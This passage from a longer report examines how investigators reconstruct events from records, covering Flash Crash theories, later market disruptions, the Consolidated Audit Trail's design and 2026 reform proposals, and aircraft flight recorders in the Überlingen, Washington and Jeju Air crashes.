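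Their paper is also not an independent check on the regulators, because some of its authors had worked at the CFTC and the joint report's account of the futures market drew partly on an early version of their analysis.

Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in the stock market, roughly their usual share. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they shifted towards selling, in line with the overall market. Berman concluded that they had joined the wave of selling as prices fell but had not directly started it.

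### Nanex and the delayed quotes

Nanex, a company that sells market data, analyzed the public quote feed in far finer detail than the SEC had. It found that huge bursts of orders were arriving at the NYSE and that the exchange's quotes were reaching the public feed late. Because the market was falling, the late quotes were too high, so the NYSE appeared to offer the best price and sellers' orders went there. Nanex also found that the quotes were timestamped only after leaving the queue that delayed them, so anyone reading the feed would have seen old prices with current timestamps.

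ai-CIO's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* reported that the exchange had confirmed delays in its price reporting, which Nanex estimated had reached 24 seconds. Benefits Canada reported that Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, suspected some firms of quote stuffing, or deliberately flooding the NYSE with orders to slow it down and profit from the price differences with other exchanges.

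Regulators examined the idea that quote stuffing caused the crash. In *"Quote stuffing" a focus in flash crash probe*, Rampton, Younglai and Spicer quoted a CFTC commissioner as saying that the agency was reviewing Nanex's data. By October, Berman thought the evidence did not support quote stuffing as the cause. Some of the firms interviewed had noticed the delays, but most of those that supply buy and sell offers used direct feeds from the exchanges and did not depend on the public one.

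That is decent evidence about the delays but weaker evidence about the bursts. A burst of orders may last only a fraction of a second, so data grouped by minute cannot show it. Nanex's data could show the bursts but not their purpose, because the public feed does not identify who sends an order or why. The order of events also counts against the theory. Slow quotes at the NYSE may well have made the crash worse for shares, but the E-mini trades on a different exchange, and its buyers had been disappearing since the morning.

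### Fragmented markets

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, studied the large seller's own trades and compared the E-mini with SPY. Both follow the same index, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices close together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. A large seller of futures can therefore reach the buyers of SPY through the arbitrageurs without trading SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If it did, the seller was left with only the buyers in the futures market, and the division of trading between venues contributed to the crash.

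According to the joint report, arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares, which seems to contradict the account of a broken connection between markets. Both accounts can be right if arbitrage worked at first and failed later, but they suggest different remedies. If the selling program was the main problem, brokers should put price limits in such programs. If the main problem was the broken connection, a more careful seller might only have delayed the crash.

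The exchange's order records can settle a smaller disagreement about how the seller's program traded, though not whether arbitrage failure or the sale was "the" cause of the crash. Nanex argued that the program only offered contracts for others to take and never submitted orders that would trade at once. Menkveld and Yueshen found, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

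### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Justice Department and the CFTC named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders misread supply and demand.

The evidence came from order messages, which record each time an order is placed, changed or cancelled. According to the CFTC, Sarao's program kept large sell orders in the E-mini book from 12:17 p.m. until 2:40 p.m. on 6 May. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. The CFTC inferred that the orders had pushed prices down and helped create the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

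Records of completed trades would not have revealed Sarao's spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues note that their data omit unfilled orders, and a spoofer places orders intending to cancel them before they are filled. The CFTC had the full E-mini order book in 2010, but the joint report mentions neither Sarao nor spoofing. Investigators with the right records may still miss something they don't know to look for.

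Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established what he did and intended, but it did not require anyone to prove that the crash would not have happened without him. The CFTC had claimed less than many headlines did. Its enforcement director said that Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions that led to the crash.

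There are good reasons to doubt that the effect was large. Sarao's program had stopped by 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. But his false sell orders may have frightened off buyers earlier in the afternoon, and the market may not have recovered by the time the program stopped, which would also fit the timestamps.

By this stage the sequence of events on 6 May was about as well established as such a sequence can be. The regulators, CME Group, and Kirilenko and colleagues agree on when the large sale took place and on the second at which the futures hit bottom. They disagree about what would have happened without Waddell & Reed's order, without Sarao's orders, or with quotes that arrived on time. To test these possibilities, investigators would need to rerun the market, but they have neither the code of the trading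 programs nor a way to repeat the decisions of the human traders. More precise timestamps would not have settled the dispute, and the formal methods for handling such questions have their own difficulties.

### The Treasury market in October 2014

A similar event hit US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so prices jumped and then fell back. No news accounted for the move. Weak retail sales figures had moved the market that morning, but they had come out an hour earlier.

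The Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC investigated jointly. Their staff report of July 2015 used records from the futures exchange and from the main electronic platforms on which dealers and trading firms trade Treasuries. These records identified the participants in each trade. As Kirilenko and colleagues note, the staff grouped accounts by type of organisation, whereas Kirilenko's team had grouped them by trading pattern.

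The records showed that market depth fell sharply in the hour before 9:33 as participants reduced the size of their offers. When prices began to move, banks' dealing desks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and some briefly stopped offering to sell. Principal trading firms, which trade rapidly with their own money, stayed in the market with smaller offers and did more than half of the trading. They also made the largest share of the trades that pushed prices further in the direction they were already moving, both as prices rose and as they fell. The staff also found unusually high levels of self-trading, in which a firm ends up on both sides of a trade, possibly because two of its programs traded with each other.

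Even so, the staff concluded that no single cause was apparent. They described several simultaneous changes, including thinner order books and a shift in who was trading, and each could have been a response to the others. For example, a firm that cuts its offers because prices are jumping makes the next jump larger. The records showed which firm placed an order but not why its programs placed it, and there was no comparable trade-by-trade record of dealers' business with their customers. Fuller records might have revealed a culprit, but they might equally have produced a longer list of reasonable reactions with no decisive step, as Reid and colleagues describe for groups of AI agents.

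### Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022

On 2 May 2022, share prices in several European countries dropped for a few minutes, and Sweden's main index lost as much as 8%. This time investigators could trace the start of the selling to a single source, Citigroup's London trading business. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings in May 2024, when they fined the business a total of £61.6 million.

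A Citigroup trader had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the figure in the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but none rejected the whole order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, and the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. A warning had appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading all of it.

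The cause of the sale is undisputed because the decisive evidence was inside one firm and included the amount the trader had meant to enter. Comparing that amount with the one actually entered was enough to identify the mistake, without a theory of how the market behaved. The regulators were also asking only whether one company's controls had been adequate, a narrower question than their American counterparts had asked in 2010. They were more cautious about the wider market, and described the drop in share indices as having coincided with the sales.

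## The Consolidated Audit Trail for US stock and options orders

After the crash of May 2010, SEC staff needed until mid-August to get the stock exchanges' order books into a single database. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) now gathers such records for every trading day. Exchanges and brokers send it a report each time they receive, change, pass on, cancel or carry out an order for US shares or listed options (exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell at a set price). The CAT's operator then combines the reports on each order into a single history.

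Earlier systems each covered part of the market. For decades brokers answered regulators' questions on paper forms called blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s but still list only completed trades. Under settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000, FINRA and the options exchanges built systems that also tracked orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which opened a review of all these sources, describes combining them as slow and error-prone. Some had no field in common, so investigators could not reliably match records across them.

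In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build one system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the SEC first proposed it. A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, runs it for them.

### One order in eight reports

Rule 613 lists what each kind of report must contain. Nearly all include a time, a code for the reporting firm and a code for the order. The first report adds the account and the order's terms, such as the stock, the quantity and the price limit. When one firm routes an order to another, both firms report it and each names the other. A modification report gives the new terms, and a trade report gives the price and quantity. An allocation report shows which accounts received the shares.

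The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) divides these steps more finely. For example, it has separate events for an order that moves between desks inside one firm and for a "child order" that a broker splits from a larger one.

Suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares at up to $20.00, then raises the limit to $20.05. Broker A routes the order to Broker B, which routes it to an exchange. The table uses invented codes and leaves out most fields.

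| | Reporter | Event | Time | Order code | Link to another report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker A | New order from account F-902, limit $20.00 | 10:00:00.000 | A-17 | |
| 2 | Broker A | Limit raised to $20.05 | 10:00:04.000 | A-18 | Replaces A-17 |
| 3 | Broker A | Routed to Broker B | 10:00:04.020 | A-18 | Sent as R-55 |
| 4 | Broker B | Accepted from Broker A | 10:00:04.005 | B-31 | Received as R-55 |
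| 5 | Broker B | Routed to the exchange | 10:00:04.012 | B-31 | Sent as X-08 |
| 6 | Exchange | Accepted from Broker B | 10:00:04.033 | E-4 | Received as X-08 |
| 7 | Exchange | Trade, 1,000 shares at $20.03 | 10:00:04.034 | E-4 | Same order code as report 6 |
| 8 | Broker A | 1,000 shares allocated to account F-902 | 10:05:00.000 | | Account code only |

The plan calls its method of joining these reports a "daisy chain". The processor follows A-17 to A-18, finds that Broker A sent A-18 as R-55, finds R-55 again in Broker B's report, and continues to the trade. It then gives the first seven reports one shared code, the CAT-Order-ID. A regulator can trace the trade back to account F-902, or start from the account and find the trade.

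According to the timestamps, Broker B accepted the order 15 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. Both clocks may be within the legal tolerance. The processor does not have to rely on the clocks, because R-55 identifies the two reports as the sending and receipt of one message.

In the Consolidated Audit Trail, each pair of neighbours on an order's route needs to share only a code of its own, and a central processor links the records afterwards. The web's Trace Context format instead passes one identifier along the whole route. The audit trail's approach suits rivals who don't want to see each other's records, but somebody must have the power to make them all report.

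The allocation is not linked to the chain. Brokers often fill several customers' orders together and divide the shares later, and the plan does not require them to tie an allocation to a particular order. An investigator has to match report 8 to the trade by account, stock, quantity and price.

### When a link fails

Firms must report by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after the trade, and the processor must run its first checks and notify them of any errors by noon. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day to send corrections, and the corrected, linked histories are due by 8 a.m. on the sixth. This is too slow to help stop a crash, but much faster than in 2010, when investigators waited more than three months for less complete data.

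Suppose Broker B wrongly enters R-56 in report 4. The report looks fine by itself, and the processor finds the problem only when it tries to join it to report 3. It then has one order that Broker A reported sending but nobody reported receiving, and another that Broker B reported receiving but nobody reported sending. Until Broker B corrects the code, the trade can be traced back only as far as Broker B. If Broker B never corrects it, an investigator must compare times and quantities, or ask the brokers.

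The processor can find this mistake only because both firms report the same message. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, wants the SEC to drop duplicate reports of orders sent to exchanges, and the SEC has asked for views on having only one side report. That would be cheaper, but the processor would have no second report to compare with the first, and it might not detect when the responsible firm leaves a report out.

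The exchanges have also suggested a cheaper linking process that would report linking errors to brokers only twice, on the second and third mornings. Brokers could still send corrections later, but they wouldn't be told whether those corrections had worked. Industry groups replied that the shorter period could make the data less accurate.

Published figures on errors are old. A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here* reported in October 2020, when firms first had to match their reports with one another's, that 1,178 firms were reporting and that 0.67% of submissions were late. That figure is a poor guide to how many histories are incomplete today, because it measures late reports rather than broken links and the system has changed a great deal since. Still, 0.67% of the 2024 volume would be about four billion records a day. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether the CAT should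 have to meet a specified error rate, and how to calculate one.

### Identifying the customer

A market identifier shows which broker handled an order, and a Firm Designated ID, assigned by the broker, shows which account it came from. Neither can show that accounts at two brokers belong to the same investor. The CAT links such accounts with a third code, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), which should be the same wherever the investor trades.

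The original plan was to collect social security numbers. To avoid storing them, the exchanges worked with SEC staff and the industry's security experts to design a two-step conversion. The broker turns the number into an interim value and sends only that value to a separate database, which converts it into the CCID. The method is less reliable for foreign investors, who may show different government documents to different brokers and end up with several CCIDs.

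Critics objected to the other data the CAT held. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, who called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action dispute the SEC's power to order the system. The SEC says securities law gives it that power. In February 2026, the court agreed to keep the case on hold until July.

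On the data itself the SEC gave way in stages:

- In March 2020 it released the exchanges from collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals.
- In January 2026 it made both changes permanent. It also let the exchanges drop names and addresses for foreign individuals, companies and the traders authorised to act for them, and delete customer details that the CAT already held.

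Regulators can still follow one CCID across the whole market if they have a specific regulatory purpose. To find out whose it is, they now have to ask a broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets, which include the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. This probably delays an inquiry into a past event more than it limits what the inquiry can find, provided the broker still has the record. The benefit is that someone who stole the CAT's data would get trading histories without names, although a big fund might be recognisable from its history.

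Removing the CCID as well would be a much larger loss, because the remaining records would not show that orders at two brokers came from one investor. The exchanges suggested this in December 2025 as a way to save money but did not formally propose it. Industry groups warned that regulators would send brokers more blue-sheet requests instead. The New York Stock Exchange had already told the SEC that its exchanges needed CCIDs to meet their own regulatory duties.

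### What regulators can and cannot see

The CAT's main advantage over the blue sheets is that it includes orders that never became trades. The SEC says regulators use this information to investigate spoofing and layering, a kind of spoofing that uses orders at several prices. No other source gives them order-level data across all the exchanges. FINRA shut down its own order audit trail in September 2021, after judging the CAT accurate and reliable enough to replace it. Even so, the first question in the April 2026 release was what regulators need such data for and whether the CAT is necessary for that purpose.

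The CAT covers listed shares and options and shares traded over the counter, meaning away from the exchanges, but not futures or Treasury bonds. It would not have recorded Navinder Sarao's orders, because they were for futures. In a repeat of 6 May 2010, it would hold the arbitrageurs' sales of shares and of the SPY fund, but not the futures they bought at the same time or the sale of 75,000 futures contracts that the joint report began with. Investigators would again need CME Group's records. Those records carry no CCID, so investigators would have to ask the firms to match a futures account to a share account.

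A smaller gap is in the orders and quotes that brokers and market makers still call out on exchange floors. The exchanges do not have to report these until the end of July 2030. They wanted a permanent exemption, but the SEC decided that they had not justified one.

The Consolidated Audit Trail does not record the reasons for an order. Every event in the CAT NMS Plan's 2026 specification is something that happened to an order or a quote. Order handling instructions come closest, but they can show only how the customer wanted a broker to carry out the order, not why the customer wanted to trade. The reports also do not include the code of the program that made the decision. In 2010, SEC staff learned only from interviews that some firms had stopped trading because they distrusted their data, and staff would still need those interviews today.

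Suppose the investor in the table runs three trading programs and an AI agent through account F-902. The eight reports would be the same whichever of them placed the order. Investigators can use the CAT to trace the order to the account and, with a broker's help, to its owner. The owner would then have to work out from private logs which of the four had placed it.

### The bill

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year and take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in about 611 billion events per trading day, or 154 trillion in total, up from 109 trillion in 2022. Options account for much of the growth. SEC staff counted 8.8 billion options quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on a typical day in March 2025.

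The exchanges and FINRA first approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025. After several rounds of savings, they cut it to $188 million that November, and they set the 2026 budget at about $156 million. That is still nearly three times the original estimate and excludes what firms spend preparing their own reports.

Brokers complain that they help pay for a system they do not control. FINRA and each exchange have one vote apiece on the committee that runs the CAT. According to FINRA, four groups of exchanges under common ownership held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers sit only on an advisory committee. The SEC cannot easily give them votes, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only exchanges and associations such as FINRA may vote on the committees that run such systems.

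In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let exchanges pass their share of the CAT's costs on to brokers. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in July 2025. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* says the main reason was that the SEC had not justified the pass-through. The exchanges and FINRA then kept the CAT running with reserves they had collected under the rejected model. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, petitioned the SEC to limit such reserves. In February 2026 the SEC declined to start an immediate rulemaking but agreed to consider limits in its wider review. A month later, in its order on a new funding model, it added that neither the court's ruling nor the CAT plan had prohibited using the reserves.

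That order, issued in March 2026, approved a temporary replacement. The exchange or FINRA pays a third of the charge on each trade, and the buyer's and seller's executing brokers each pay a third. Exchanges may not add a fee that passes their third directly to brokers, but they can try to recover it through their general fees. The CAT may bill brokers under this model only until the end of March 2028. The SEC has published for comment a fee notice with a rate of $0.000001 per share for May to December 2026. At that rate, Broker B would pay a tenth of a cent for the order in the table. Within eight days of the SEC's approval, the American Securities Association and others challenged the new model in the same court.

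### Keeping less for less time

Some of the savings come from doing less with the data, or from keeping it for a shorter time. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking and the rules on reprocessing late records. An order of March 2026 added a spending cap and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete:

- all CAT data after three years;
- options market makers' quotes after six months;
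- public options quote data after six months;
- interim versions of the processed data after 15 days.

Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) quotes the SEC's aim of cutting costs while "maintaining core regulatory functionality". That may well be right for routine surveillance, since most checks look at recent trading, but some cases take years. US authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. If his orders had been for shares and this rule had applied, the CAT's copy could have been deleted nearly two years before he was charged. Brokers and exchanges might still have had their own records, but investigators would have had to collect and join them as they did in 2010.

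The six-month limit on keeping market makers' options quotes could matter sooner. After a crash in options, those quotes would show when market makers stopped offering to buy. The joint report on the Flash Crash took nearly five months, and an inquiry that began after a report that slow would have only a few weeks to save the quotes.

### The November 2026 proposal

In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether it should own the CAT and whether it should scrap the system and build another. By August, the SEC had received hundreds of comments and its chairman, Paul Atkins, planned to rescind Rule 613, according to Roland (2026) in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*.

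The SEC issued the formal proposal on 20 November. According to Randall, it would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or to an organisation it chose. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's budget. Atkins said the change would make the CAT "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs". Randall also reports that it would remove more than $100 million in annual costs. That figure probably includes cuts that the exchanges and FINRA have already made. If the full amount were instead subtracted from the 2026 budget, about $56 million would remain, almost exactly the 2016 estimate.

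Firms that disagree about much else want Congress to pay for the audit trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and Citadel among the supporters, along with SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and banks. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. Having to ask Congress for the money each year would give the SEC a reason to keep the system small, but in a bad year the SEC might run short and cut the retention period again.

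The proposal would do less for people who worry about surveillance, since it would move the records of everyone's trading from a company owned by the exchanges and FINRA to the government. Iacovella's association still welcomed it, perhaps because the records no longer included customers' names. The clock tolerances for brokers would stay the same, but Legis1 reports that firms would have to keep their clock synchronisation logs for at least three years, down from the five FINRA now requires.

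The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has given no date for a final decision. Until it adopts a new rule, Rule 613 stays in force and the exchanges and FINRA remain responsible for the CAT.

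## Aircraft recorders and accident investigation

A market regulator can learn from order records what a trader did, but seldom why. Air accident investigators can more easily learn why pilots acted as they did, because an airliner carries one recorder for measurements and another for sound, which captures the pilots' conversation. International rules specify in advance who will examine the recorders after a crash.

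### What the recorders hold

The flight data recorder stores readings from the aircraft's sensors and controls. US rules require at least 88 kinds of reading on newer airliners and set a minimum rate for each. The recorder must store vertical acceleration eight times a second, for example, and altitude, airspeed and heading once a second. It keeps at least the last 25 hours.

The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' radio calls and conversation, and whatever else a microphone on the overhead panel picks up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that investigators can work out an engine's speed from its noise on the recording, and hear a stall warning or the landing gear coming down.

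Each recorder keeps its memory in an armoured, insulated case, usually near the tail, which tends to be damaged least in a crash. The case has to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under 6,000 metres of water. A beacon helps searchers find it in the sea.

To put the recordings on one timeline, investigators look for events that more than one recorder captured. The most useful is a radio call. The data recorder registers the pilot pressing the transmit button, the voice recorder captures the words, and the control tower's recording has the same words with a time code. By comparing several calls, investigators can work out how far apart the clocks were and whether the difference was growing. They can then add radar tracks and the positions that most aircraft broadcast through a system called ADS-B.

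### From two hours of sound to 25

Until recently, US rules required voice recorders to keep only the last two hours. A recorder overwrites its oldest audio for as long as it has power, so a crew that keeps flying after a near miss will erase the evidence. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and passed over two aircraft before it climbed away. The recorder had overwritten the audio of the incident by the time the airline's officials learned how serious it was.

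The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018. It had listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings since 2003, and by January 2024 it had at least 14 more. Congress required the longer recordings for airliners in 2024, and the FAA extended the requirement to smaller aircraft. The FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets the current deadlines.

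| Aircraft | Must have a 25-hour voice recorder |
|---|---|
| New aircraft for US airlines, and new airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airline aircraft, and existing airliner types with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

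The two middle rows apply only to aircraft that already have to carry a voice recorder. Since 2021, the EU has required new aircraft above 27,000 kg to carry voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio.

Aircraft recordings are getting longer, while the SEC is allowing more data to be deleted from the Consolidated Audit Trail. Cost explains much of the difference. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000.

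### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was directing both aircraft. Each aircraft also had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and warns the crew if one comes too close. If the danger grows, the two TCAS computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

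*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, draws on the recorders from the Boeing and the Tupolev, radar data, the recording of the controller's radio and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's held essential data about both aircraft. The first data recorder that investigators recovered from the Tupolev turned out to be a spare that the aircraft was carrying.

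In an appendix, the BFU gives each crew member, the controller and TCAS a separate line on a chart of the last minute. Condensed, it looks like this:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot starts down just as TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend", and the pilot obeys | Finishes the instruction |
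| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out the "climb" call, and the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 21:35:03 | The crew acknowledges | | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | | The radar picture first shows the Boeing descending |
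| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision | |

No single recording shows the whole conflict. On the Boeing's voice recorder, two pilots correctly follow TCAS. On the Tupolev's, a crew has to choose between two contradictory orders without knowing that the other aircraft is also descending. The controller's radio recording contains an ordinary instruction, given too late. Investigators had to line up all three recordings to see that the controller had sent the Tupolev in the same direction as TCAS was sending the Boeing.

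The controller had almost no way of finding this out. TCAS sent nothing to the ground, and the radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. Part of the Boeing crew's report was incomprehensible because both pilots spoke at once, and during the rest a third aircraft called in at the next desk. A merged timeline can hide how little the controller knew, because its reader sees the danger at a moment when nobody involved could. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) starts with a more detailed timeline built from the viewpoints of the two crews and the controller.

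The Tupolev crew's airline manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were also incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes. The other causes were the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS command, and the practice in Zurich of leaving one controller alone at night, which managers had tolerated for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone because technicians had switched off the main lines for maintenance.

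Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used the recorded data to run simulations of TCAS. The simulations confirmed that TCAS had worked as designed and that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed it. Another simulation tested a modification that engineers had already developed. With it, TCAS would have reversed its commands when the Tupolev kept descending, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the new command. These simulations are persuasive because TCAS follows fixed rules and gives the same commands for the same inputs, but the results still depend on assumptions about what the pilots would have done.

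The record was weakest in the control room. Zurich's radar computer issued an audible collision warning 32 seconds before the crash, and nobody noticed it. No microphone recorded the room, so investigators could not check how loud the warning had been or what else was going on. The system also did not record the output of the backup radar display the controller was using. The BFU recommended recording the background sound at controllers' desks and what their screens show.

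### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew about 20 seconds before the collision to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind".

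The NTSB set transcripts from the helicopter, the tower and the jet side by side to show what each crew could hear. The helicopter was the hardest to place in time because its recorder was not designed to store the time or the aircraft's position. Investigators found the moment of impact in the helicopter's rotor speed and acceleration data, and gave it the time of impact from the jet's recorder. Radio calls helped them align the voice recordings.

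The helicopter's recorder should also have logged each press of the transmit button, but those data were missing. They might not have helped, because a recorder that checks the button once a second, the minimum rate for US airliners, would miss a 0.8-second press about one time in five.

#### Two altitudes for one helicopter

The records matched on most points but differed on the helicopter's altitude. The difference mattered because the helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 feet. Its recorder held two kinds of altitude. Radio altitude, measured by timing a radio beam that bounces off the surface below, was about 278 feet when the helicopter hit the jet. The altitude calculated from air pressure was about 100 feet lower.

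Part of the confusion came from a wrong label. The recorder's documentation called the second figure "barometric altitude", which would mean it was already adjusted for the day's air pressure, but the wiring diagrams showed it was not. The NTSB made the correction, but the gap remained.

Investigators then looked for heights they knew independently. The jet's radio altitude at impact was within 10 feet of the helicopter's, and the damage showed that the helicopter had struck the jet from below. At the places where the helicopter had taken off and landed earlier that evening, the pressure figure was 80 to 100 feet below the true height of the ground. Investigators concluded that the pressure figure was too low to rely on.

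The pilots' altimeters worked from the same air pressure but had a separate mechanism, so what the pilots had seen was still unknown. The altimeters from the wreckage did not settle this, with one pointer near 650 feet and the other near 150. The Army then flew three similar helicopters with cameras on the pilots' chests to film the instruments. All three altimeters read low. The Army calculated that the instrument itself could be out by 20 to 45 feet, and that the airflow around a helicopter with external fuel tanks could add another 50. Warm weather on the day of the test accounted for a further 36.

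The NTSB found that altimeter errors as large as the accident helicopter's could build up even when every part was within its specification. Replacing the altimeter, which *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) calls "faulty", would therefore not solve the problem. The NTSB blamed the Army for failing to make sure its pilots knew how large the permitted errors could be.

#### What the NTSB found

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not reviewed it regularly and had not acted on warnings. It also lists as causes that the air traffic system relied too much on pilots to see and avoid one another, that the helicopter crew did not do this effectively, that the tower team was overloaded, and that the Army had not explained the altimeter errors. The NTSB treats the limits of the two aircraft's warning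 systems as a contributing factor, although simulations showed that a newer system, modified to give instructions at lower altitudes, would have cut the risk of collision by more than 90%.

The recorders directly support only some of this, because they show just where the helicopter was, what its crew heard and what they said. The evidence against the FAA's route came from charts, interviews, a public hearing and years of data on earlier close encounters. An investigator with perfect recordings of that evening and nothing else would probably have blamed the helicopter crew and the controller.

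### Jeju Air flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed at Muan in South Korea without its wheels down, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 people. Both recorders survived but had stopped about four minutes before the impact, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*.

Investigators could work as usual on the period before the recorders stopped. They matched the two recorders with the tower's radio communications and published a timeline in seconds, as The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped* describes. The tower cleared the aircraft to land, then warned of birds at 8:57:50 a.m. The recordings end about a minute later.

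The missing minutes are the ones in which the crew abandoned the first landing, turned back and came in with the wheels up. Other evidence covers some of that time:

- The tower's recording holds the crew's distress call, which came just after the recorders stopped.
- The aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts ended at the same moment as the recordings. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* notes that this supports the theory of a complete loss of electrical power.
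- Video of the landing shows the aircraft sliding along the runway on its belly.
- Both engines contained DNA from Baikal teal, a migratory duck, according to SBS News' *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash*.

All of this evidence is about the aircraft, and very little of it reveals what the pilots knew or intended. Video can show that the wheels were up, for instance, but not whether the crew forgot them, could not lower them or ran out of time. The preliminary report, a month after the crash, did not explain the position of the landing gear or the missing recordings.

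With a small backup battery, the voice recorder would have captured much of the missing sound. Since 2010, US rules have required newly built airliners to have about ten minutes of backup power for the voice recorder, but the Jeju Air aircraft dated from 2009. The case also shows that having two recorders does not protect against a fault that stops both at once.

### Who investigates, and who takes part

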